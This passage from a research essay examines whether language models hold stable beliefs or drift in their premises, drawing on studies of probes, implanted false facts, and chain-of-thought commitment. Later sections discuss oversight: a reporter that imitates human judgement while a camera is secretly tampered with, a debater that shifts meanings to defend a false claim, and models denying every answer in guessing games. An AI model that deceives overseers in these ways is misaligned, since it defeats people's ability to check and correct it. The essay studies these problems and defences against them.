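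The researchers ran the same test with a model playing a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. Without saved reasoning, the models were consistent in 2 to 26 per cent of cases, so a student might spend the whole session trying to diagnose an illness the model had never chosen. Saved reasoning raised the rate to between 16 and 82 per cent, so keeping a record is not always enough to make a model consistent.

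Results from another guessing game also suggest that a written record helps. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) required three models to write their chosen object in a separate field on every turn. When the researchers copied the game and asked each copy about a different object, none of the models denied every object unless the prompt gave them a reason to avoid losing. By contrast, two of the three GPT-4o versions in the number test denied everything. But the study counted only complete denials, so it would have missed a model that said yes to two objects in different copies.

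### From secrets to facts

Most background premises are less arbitrary than a secret number. A model that says Madrid is the capital of Spain does not need to pick a city during the conversation, because training has already made "Madrid" by far the most likely answer. A hangman word that is the same in every game is similar. Tufino makes a related point to students who wonder why a model whose secret object changes from a lamp to a car can reliably solve textbook physics problems. A physics problem has only a few acceptable continuations, compared with thousands for "think of an object."

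Other facts are less settled. In the reversed-question experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave the same date for *Taal*, but its dates for *Puratchikkaaran* varied widely. The *Taal* date was effectively fixed before the model wrote anything, while the *Puratchikkaaran* date looks more like a secret number. The spread does not prove that the weights lack the right date, however. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model ranked the right answer highest internally but still failed to write it.

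Premises about the user are often the most similar to the guessing game. If the prompt doesn't mention a country, the weights can make the model more likely to assume France than Belgium, but they can't contain this user's location. Strong defaults are an exception. If a model's code stores passwords with MD5 in every sample, the model may not be choosing between MD5 and bcrypt in each run.

### Premises and answers in a chain of thought

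A chain of thought can record a premise before the model writes its answer. Once the model has written "the user is probably in France", that sentence influences every later token, as the recorded secret did in Shkolnikov's experiment. Two samples can therefore start from the same state and diverge at the sentence where each first names a country.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in its reasoning at which a model settles on an answer. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and measured its confidence. In most cases, a single sentence produced the largest rise. That sentence came on average 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the task, and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through for GPT-OSS 20B. They then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS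 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they altered numbers up to that sentence, and in 95 per cent when they altered numbers after it.

The study included only problems for which reasoning clearly improved the answer, so it can't show how often the answer was settled before the reasoning began. Other experiments have looked for earlier decisions, with mixed results:

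- Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read a model's final answer from its activations early in the reasoning on easy recall questions. On hard science questions, the reasoning contributed more.
- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations the other way flipped 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test.
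- *Why2Speak* (2026) found little trace of a model's decision to intervene before it reasoned, beyond what the prompt itself made predictable. When the same model answered without reasoning, a probe could identify the decision almost perfectly before the first word.

These results concern answers and actions, and a model can settle on an answer without settling on the premise behind it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 samples, which makes sense only if the car is already at the car wash. It usually recommended walking even when the prompt included the fact that the car was in the user's driveway. In one sample, the model considered walking speed, weather and effort in its reasoning and briefly mentioned that the car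 might be parked near the car wash, but never settled where it was.

Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for the answer before it appeared in the text. It answered "walk" for 15 of 22 samples, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" for five of the six samples that eventually recommended driving. The numbers are small and the tool was unreliable, since its success rate on a basic check ranged from 2 to 11 out of 16 depending on how Jo worded the question. Still, the written reasoning contains no sign that the model ever adopted a premise about the car's location. An answer may need a background premise to make sense even if the model never represented that premise.

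Even a model that has settled its answer has not necessarily found the right one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a small Qwen model questions such as whether four numbers add up to an even total, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where the probabilities are those of the model giving each verdict next. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, provided that the preference did not switch before the verdict appeared. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, and it also happened in eight runs with a wrong verdict. Simply restarting the model partway through at temperature 0 would not have revealed this, because a deterministic model always repeats the same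 ending.

### When contradictory samples are self-contradictions

A person who gives different birth years for a friend on different days has usually changed their mind, misremembered or lied. Two samples from the same prompt can contradict each other without any of these happening. When ChatGPT gave two birth years for William T. Freeman, it wrote the second sentence without the first in its prompt, so the second did not retract anything the model had committed to. Mündler and colleagues call such pairs self-contradictory, which is fair if it means only that the same model wrote both.

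The charge of self-contradiction is stronger when the first premise is already in the text. GPT-4o wrote that the Earth is round and then described a flat one, and in the long guessing game its earlier answers were available to check. These are contradictions within one conversation, whether or not the model believed anything about the Earth or had an object in mind. A sample can also depart from a strong tendency in the weights, as when a model that nearly always names Madrid names Barcelona once. Calling that a self-contradiction requires evidence that the tendency amounts to a belief.

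We should be similarly careful about accusing a model of lying. If a model denies all ten numbers but never chose one, it hasn't concealed a choice, though any claim to have thought of a number was false. The same caution applies when a user asks a model what it assumed in an earlier answer. If that answer contains a program that keeps sessions in temporary memory, the model can read that choice from the text. But if it adds that it expected the server never to restart, it may be coming up with that reason for the first time.

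## Whether stable beliefs lie beneath the answers

A model that nearly always names Madrid as the capital of Spain may believe that it is, or may just have a strong tendency to write "Madrid". A *model belief* is a stable internal state that tracks whether something is true and guides the model's answers and actions across contexts. A model misreports its belief when it contradicts that belief in a sample. If it has no belief on the matter, it can produce two contradictory samples without misreporting anything.

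### What would justify attributing a belief

The simplest standard for belief is based only on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked directly. By this standard, a model that gives different release dates for a film in different samples has no belief about the date. The standard works poorly for background premises because nobody asks about them directly. A model could say that MD5 is unsafe for passwords whenever someone asks, yet still use it in every login program it writes.

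Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. A common way to find out how confident a person is in a claim is to offer a bet on it, but they doubt that this works on a model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. They propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

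- *Accuracy*: on questions that the model should be able to answer, the state usually matches the truth.
- *Coherence*: the model's states fit together logically and do not change when a sentence is reworded. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" registers as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truth in every subject, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers.
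- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a method detects truth, because researchers can check it only on settled facts. On such facts, "true" nearly always coincides with "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online", so the method may be detecting one of those instead. A claim like "string theory is the correct framework for quantum gravity" can't help tell these apart, because nobody knows whether it is true. Coherence is easier to check on open questions. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't represent both claims as true. But what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so a coherence check may not rule out that the method is detecting that.

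To test whether a model uses an internal state when it answers, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Suppose they alter it so that the model represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably relying on that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. This matters less than it seems for separate chats, because a model with no memory of one chat cannot have revised its beliefs by the next. Whether its beliefs stay the same when the wording or task changes is a matter of coherence and uniformity.

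### Three accounts of contradictory samples

In the reversed-question experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro's figure for the length of *The Great Hunt* depended on how the question was worded. One explanation is that the model has a single estimate, possibly an uncertain one, but misreports it because the wording distorts its answer. If so, the estimate inside the model should stay the same while the answers change.

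Another explanation is that the model has several beliefs, each tied to a context. Philosophers call this *fragmentation*. Their standard example comes from David Lewis, who wrote in 1982 that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true but not all three, as with the three premises about the train.

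Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how Lewis might have behaved. If asked which way was north, he would point at a right angle to the street when he was on Nassau Street, but along the track when he was on the train. He would not give up or choose directions at random, as somebody who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would. Egan therefore attributes two consistent maps to him, one on which the street and the railway both run east–west and another on which they both run north–south. Lewis wrote that such a body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

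Fragmentation also covers information that a person can reach by one route and not by another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H when asked how he knows her, but he can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. They represent such a mind with an *access table*, which lists what information is available under each condition. Gemini's answers about the book would fit into a similar table.

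| Who | Condition | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Given a name, asked for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Given the apartment, asked for a name | Nothing relevant |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Asked whether *The Great Hunt* is the longer book | Usually over 800 pages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Asked whether the other book is longer | About 600 pages |

In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo replace each entry with a full set of probabilities. The model in the earlier example, which asserts A in 90 per cent of samples under one phrasing and 20 per cent under another, could then have a confidence in A of 0.9 under the first phrasing and 0.2 under the second.

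Such a table can fit any behaviour if every wording of every question gets its own row, but then it only lists what the model did. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to account for most of a subject's behaviour but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A fragment should also predict new behaviour. For example, anyone who knows which map Lewis uses on the train can predict where he will point if asked the way to Ottawa. If Gemini really believes under one condition that the book has 600 pages, its estimate of the reading time under that condition should also reflect 600 pages.

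Fragmentation does little to explain why reruns of the same prompt contradict each other. The samples start under the same condition, so the contradiction must come from uncertainty within one fragment or from a random difference early in the text. For example, if a model happens to write "the user is probably in France", that creates a new condition for the rest of its answer.

The remaining account is that the model has no belief about the premise. The general form of this view is that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. This reply shows that models could have beliefs, but whether they do is a question for experiments.

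The no-belief account is more persuasive when applied to particular premises. Qwen3-8B may not have represented the car's location at all when it recommended walking to the car wash. The same model could have a single belief about Madrid, fragmented beliefs about a book's length, and no belief about the user's country.

### How a truth probe works

To look for a state that stays the same while answers change, researchers train probes, like the one that predicted a model's lean towards yes or no. They usually make a truth probe as follows:

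1. The researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run the model on each statement and save its activations at one layer, often those for the last token. The result is a list of thousands of numbers, *h*.
3. They fit a formula that turns *h* into a probability that the statement is true.
4. They test the formula on statements that they didn't use to fit it.

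For a linear probe the formula is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 1 and −1 and *b* = 0. A statement with activations (2, 1) would score 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. One with activations (0, 2) would score −2, which gives 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each statement lies.

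Researchers often report a probe's performance as its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after it had been trained on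 some other negated sentences. The probe may have been detecting that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together, which they do with or without the "not".

### Typing errors, translation and word order

A probe may fail on new wording even when the model's activations still encode whether the sentence is true. For example, a model might represent the truth of ordinary sentences along one direction in its activations and the truth of negated sentences along another. A probe fitted only to ordinary sentences would then fail on negated ones, but a new probe fitted to negated sentences would work.

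In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on statements from four datasets. They altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, machine translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), and trained new probes on each altered version. They used linear probes, small neural networks, and a method that asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

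With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements, and the neural-network probe's starting AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets. Performance fell as the wording became less familiar. It fell about as fast on questions the model could answer correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer to the standard wording did not indicate a more robust internal state.

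Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens, each with probability *p*ᵢ given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 1/4. For one family of models whose training data is public, the researchers confirmed that wording with high perplexity tended to be rare in that data.

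Two of the alterations don't fit the pattern. Translation reduced the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't be the whole explanation. Negation neither raised perplexity nor harmed the performance of the retrained neural-network probe. The earlier failure on negated sentences was therefore probably due to the probe, and the model probably did represent whether those sentences were true. The retrained probe may still have found this information in a different place for negated sentences, which would count against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein mention evidence of this from another study, which found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

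The fall in performance is evidence against a single stable belief that all wordings can elicit, but it has other possible explanations. Typing errors can destroy a sentence's meaning, and a person would also struggle with a badly garbled one. The probes used only the last token's activations, so they would miss information stored elsewhere. The rate of decline is also uncertain, because the study reports slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 in different analyses of the neural-network probe with Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU benchmark.

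The most important limitation for premise drift is that the researchers did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically produce rewordings that are both unusual and faithful. Users rarely write in Yoda's word order, and the study did not test whether a model's internal state changes between "How many people died?" and "What was the death toll?"

### Treating invented claims as true

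*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) kept the wording fixed and changed which other claims counted as true. It tested 21 open models with a method called P-StaT, using statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. Some statements were true, some were false, and two other kinds had no real-world truth value. Of these, some were fictional ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others used invented words that the models had probably never seen ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

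In the behavioural test, the researchers put 100 of these statements at the start of the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. A *retraction* occurred when a model called a true statement true without the added text but not with it. The retraction rate is the share of the true statements a model accepted at first that it then retracted. The table shows the median rate across models for two of the three subjects.

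| Statements added to the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements caused more retractions than familiar fiction. In a parallel test with probes, retraction rates were much lower, at under 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicines and 8 per cent for definitions.

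The misreporting account predicts that the models' beliefs would hardly move while their answers changed, but the probe test does not show this, because the researchers added nothing to the prompt. They relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, fitted a new probe and checked whether it still classified the real statements as true. The model processed the same real statements and produced the same activations each time, so its internal state could not have changed. A low retraction rate shows that a probe can group invented claims with true ones and still classify most of the true ones as true. The researchers would have had to probe the model while it was processing the added text to find out whether that text changed its internal state.

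The behavioural retractions are changes in output, but they may not be changes of belief. After 100 sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might reasonably treat the question as being about an invented world and answer "neither". Since both "false" and "neither" counted as retractions, the retraction rates don't show how often a model contradicted its earlier answer outright. Some of the retracted statements were also doubtful to begin with, such as the claim that a violin is a string.

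### Facts that researchers implanted

Researchers can also test for belief by giving a model a false fact and checking how widely it affects the model's answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to obvious falsehoods. One was that cakes bake best at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three ways of implanting the claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and further training on about 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true.

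They then measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. To test internal similarity, they checked whether a truth probe trained on general knowledge classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

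| Method | Model uses the claim in related tasks | Model keeps the claim when challenged | Standard probe classifies the claim as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Edited weights | Rarely | Rarely | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

All the methods did worse on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Other claims instilled by training on documents persisted even after extended reasoning. In a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking had almost no effect on these claims.

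When claims were introduced through system prompts, the standard probe usually classified them as true, but the models often gave them up under pressure. The probe may detect whether a claim is true *according to the text so far*, which is closer to Stalnaker's acceptance than to belief. If so, a probe could also classify a user's false premise as true when the model has accepted it only for the sake of the conversation.

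In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained a probe to tell true claims from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible claims taught through documents. The researchers note that a probe can distinguish a claim from ordinary knowledge even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to that.

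One implanted claim was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The force is actually proportional to 1/*r*², so doubling the distance *r* between two bodies reduces it to a quarter, not to an eighth as the false law implies. A model trained on documents about the false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

Fragmentation describes this case well. The model used incompatible premises in the two tasks, and it had done more than memorise the false one, since claims of this kind also affected the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The idea that the model held a single belief and misreported it fits less well, because it is hard to say which of the two laws it was misreporting. But the researchers created the conflict by training a false law into a model that had already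 learned the true one, so the case shows that a model can contain such fragments but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Sutradhar and Roger studied false facts supplied in the prompt in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its system prompt, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. They also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations partway through the model into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared far more often when the original model processed a false fact than when there was no fact to process. The model was reading a reply written by another model, but measurements on the prompt alone gave similar results. Qwen3-8B therefore seems to have adopted the premise for the sake of the answer while its activations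 marked it as false.

The researchers then trained the model to treat any fact in a special tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the share of replies that used the tagged fact without mentioning its source rose from 9 to 86 per cent. The lens also no longer detected signs of falsehood. But under repeated challenge, the model gave up tagged facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. In a further round of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which they acknowledge made their main measure harder to trust. A model that stops writing "the provided facts state" may have come to believe the fact, or may only have learned to leave out the phrase.

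### Consistent answers without stable beliefs

A model that always gives the same answer may still lack a stable belief. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that models could answer a question identically in every sample, then quickly abandon the answer when mildly distracting text was added to the prompt. They propose also asking about related facts, and treating a belief as robust only if the answers are consistent. For example, a model that says Madrid is the capital of Spain should also say that the Spanish government is based there.

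*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that state something false while playing a character. The user asks a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim, and a judge decides whether the reply fits the claim, contradicts it or hedges. A reply that contradicts the claim is good evidence that the model was only playing a part, but a reply that fits it is weaker evidence of belief, because the model may still be playing the character. Asking the follow-up in a new chat would remove the character, but it would also remove the claim that the model was supposed to have believed.

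A model's answers can also be consistent when the reasoning behind them is not. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preference among several options stayed the same as its text grew longer. Every option was correct, so a model could not do well just by knowing the answer. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also made logical failures more common, so the paper concludes that consistent beliefs and consistency on the surface do not necessarily go together.

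The "belief" measured in this test is closer to a commitment. Every option is correct, so a preference for one cannot track the truth. A model that consistently picks the same option might therefore still give different answers about the length of a book.

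## What shifting premises mean for oversight

Suppose a bank has a language model write login programs for thousands of internal tools. Nobody has time to read them all, so an engineer tries out twenty, finds that they work, and lets the model carry on. Shifting premises give a reason to doubt this kind of approval:

1. An overseer checks a few of a model's answers and approves them.
2. Whether each answer is acceptable depends on a background premise that the overseer has not examined.
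3. Answers that nobody checked may rest on a different premise.
4. Approval of the checked answers therefore does not extend to the rest.

### How far approval extends

Step 1 describes most large-scale use of models, but overseers don't have to rely on spot checks. A second model can read every answer and check for anything listed in its instructions, such as passwords stored with MD5. It is less reliable with premises that the instructions don't mention, and it may share the same premises as the model it monitors.

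Step 2 applies to fewer premises than it seems. Nearly every answer has background premises, but many do not affect whether the answer is acceptable. An engineer who notices that a program uses bcrypt can add bcrypt to the prompt as a requirement, and it is then no longer a background premise. The argument therefore applies only to premises that matter and that the overseer missed, perhaps because the overseer takes them for granted too.

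The experiments above support step 3, although the rates range from a small fraction of a per cent to about half, depending on the model, the premise and what changed between samples.

The conclusion is too strong, because checking a random sample of programs does limit how many of the unread ones are likely to be bad. If the engineer picks twenty at random, looks at how each one stores passwords and finds bcrypt every time, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 14 per cent of the programs use another method. This limit applies only to the premise she examined, so she would learn nothing about password storage if she merely tried logging in. It also applies only to requests like those she sampled, and may not hold next month if requests are worded differently or come at the end of long conversations.

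### Low rates and many runs

One reply is that measured rates are often low. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget contradicted itself systematically on only two of 4,834 reversed pairs. If a harmful premise appears in one answer in 10,000, most users will never see it.

A company that runs the model a million times will probably see a rare premise at least once. If the answers are independent, the chance of this is one minus the chance of missing the premise, which the earlier formula gives.

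| Share of answers with the premise | At least one in 20 checked | At least one in 1,000 | At least one in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |

At the rate in the middle row, a reviewer who reads twenty answers will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a million answers will contain about a hundred bad ones.

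This shows that rare premises will turn up, as rare mistakes by people do. Whether they matter depends on the harm they cause. A bank could find and fix a hundred programs that use MD5, but it may be unable to undo a single deletion of customer records. Cases may also cluster. If one wording of a request reliably leads to MD5, every team that uses that wording will get a weak program.

Selection can make a rare premise common. Suppose the bank's software draws 100 programs for each tool and keeps the fastest one that passes its tests. MD5 is much faster than bcrypt, which is slow by design to hinder attackers. If 1 per cent of the model's programs use MD5 and the software always keeps the fastest, the chance that it keeps one with MD5 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the tests penalise weak storage instead, the software will keep a program with MD5 only when all 100 use it, which will practically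 never happen. If the scoring doesn't depend on storage, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

A rate measured on single samples is therefore a poor guide to a system that chooses among many samples or retries until something works. The engineer can deal with this by reviewing the programs the software selected, as long as she checks the right feature.

### Asking the model

If an overseer asks a model what it assumed, the reply is another sample, from a different prompt. This is a problem for *belief elicitation*, which means any method of finding out what a model takes to be true as opposed to what it says on one occasion.

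Suppose a model assumes in 70 per cent of its answers that a user is in France, and in the rest that the user is in Belgium. When asked in a new chat which country it would assume, it names the two countries in the same proportions. These replies reflect its overall tendencies accurately, but any one reply will match the assumption in any one answer only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the prompt includes the original answer, the model can read any assumption visible there, but it may still make up the reason for it.

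Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine a harder version of the problem. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like. The raters themselves presuppose that the camera shows what is in the room. This holds for simple plans, but a capable system might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

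To predict that video, the system must have inferred that somebody would tamper with the camera. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses but does not report. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter* to the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts the system's picture of events into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person who watched the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data doesn't favor the translator. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the diamond's owner most needs the truth. The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's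 first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

One strategy that Christiano and colleagues discuss is to penalise inconsistency across inputs. For example, tampering might be obvious in one of two nearly identical situations and invisible in the other. A human simulator would report tampering only where it is obvious, and a person who compared the two answers might become suspicious. A simulator that treats each input separately has no way to make its answers consistent with each other.

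They object that training might then produce a reporter that is good at looking consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. Whether cheating would take more computation than answering honestly remains open. If it did, training might favour honesty, and they describe their argument against the strategy as far from watertight.

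A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reverses the idea and rewards reporters for being sensitive to what happens. For example, a diamond might be safe, or a thief might have taken it and hacked the camera to produce exactly the same video. A human simulator, which answers according to what people can see, must give the same answer in both cases, so its perfect agreement is a sign that it isn't tracking what happened to the diamond.

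All of this assumes that the model knows something. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and consider only cases where few people would dispute that the model has it. One sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that reliably correlates with the fact and helps the model do its task. The fact that a camera was hacked would pass this test. When the prompt gives no hint of the user's country, the model would have no such feature for it, and a perfect method of eliciting latent knowledge would find nothing to report.

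### Cross-examination in debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes another approach to oversight, AI debate, in which two powerful systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a human judges the outcome. Each debater can point out a flaw in part of the other's argument, then in a smaller piece of that part, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim by changing what a word means depending on which part of its argument is challenged. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each part is true if "between" includes 5, but adding them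 then counts 5 twice. The judge sees only the part under challenge, so the debater can choose its background premise about which range includes 5 after learning which part that is.

Cross-examination keeps a debater from changing what an ambiguous phrase means to suit each attack. The opponent can ask a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the first part, since 5 would then count twice unless the first range leaves it out. If it says no, the opponent attacks the second part, which then contains only one prime. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

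The method works even if the debater had no meaning in mind. Suppose it never decided whether to include 5, and its copies do so in 60 per cent of samples. The chance that ten copies all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the opponent can almost certainly show a contradiction. An honest debater who used a word loosely could be caught in the same way. Its best protection is to write the definition down at the start, since models in Shkolnikov's guessing game nearly always kept to a choice once it was written down.

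*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a mathematical version of debate that allows for randomness. One debater claims that a random procedure gives a certain result with probability at least two thirds. At each step, it states how likely the next outcome is. If its opponent accepts the figure, the protocol draws the outcome at random and the debate continues. If the opponent disputes it, the judge checks that one figure. The debater can be honest about a step that could go either way because it commits to a probability rather than an outcome.

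Cross-examination has limits, even when it clarifies what a debater means. A debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce with different rules. A debater also won't question a premise that it shares with its opponent. If both debaters are copies of a model that assumes MD5 is safe, a debate about the bank's login program may never address password storage.

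Debate also assumes that a debater assigned the wrong side knows it is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater convinced of a false position could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the truth. A debater with no stable belief on the question may be able to do the same, because it would adopt whatever premises its side needed.

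### Adding irrelevant sentences

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) borrow the idea of cross-examination for a test that needs no debate. They add a sentence before a question, on the same general topic but irrelevant to the answer, and check whether the model's answers change. For example, one question gives the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace on two days and asks for the difference. The added sentence says that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend.

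They call their measure *cross-contextual consistency*, or C3:

C3 = 1 − *D*(*P*, *P*′)

Here *P* is the distribution of the model's answers to the plain question, *P*′ is the distribution averaged over versions with an added sentence, and *D* is the distance between the two, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where two answers either match or don't, the square of this distance before scaling is Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)². That is twice the excess conflict due to wording defined earlier, so C3 measures much the same thing, but with added context instead of a paraphrase.

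The researchers drew 30 answers per question in each condition and tested whether C3 predicted which answers were correct. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones (guessing gives 0.5), averaged over 16 models. "Resampling" scores an answer by how often reruns of the same prompt agree.

| Questions | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Model's stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
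| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

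C3 did best on every set of questions, though sometimes only by a small margin. Asking the models for their confidence was almost useless. On the statistics questions, even C3 was not much better than guessing.

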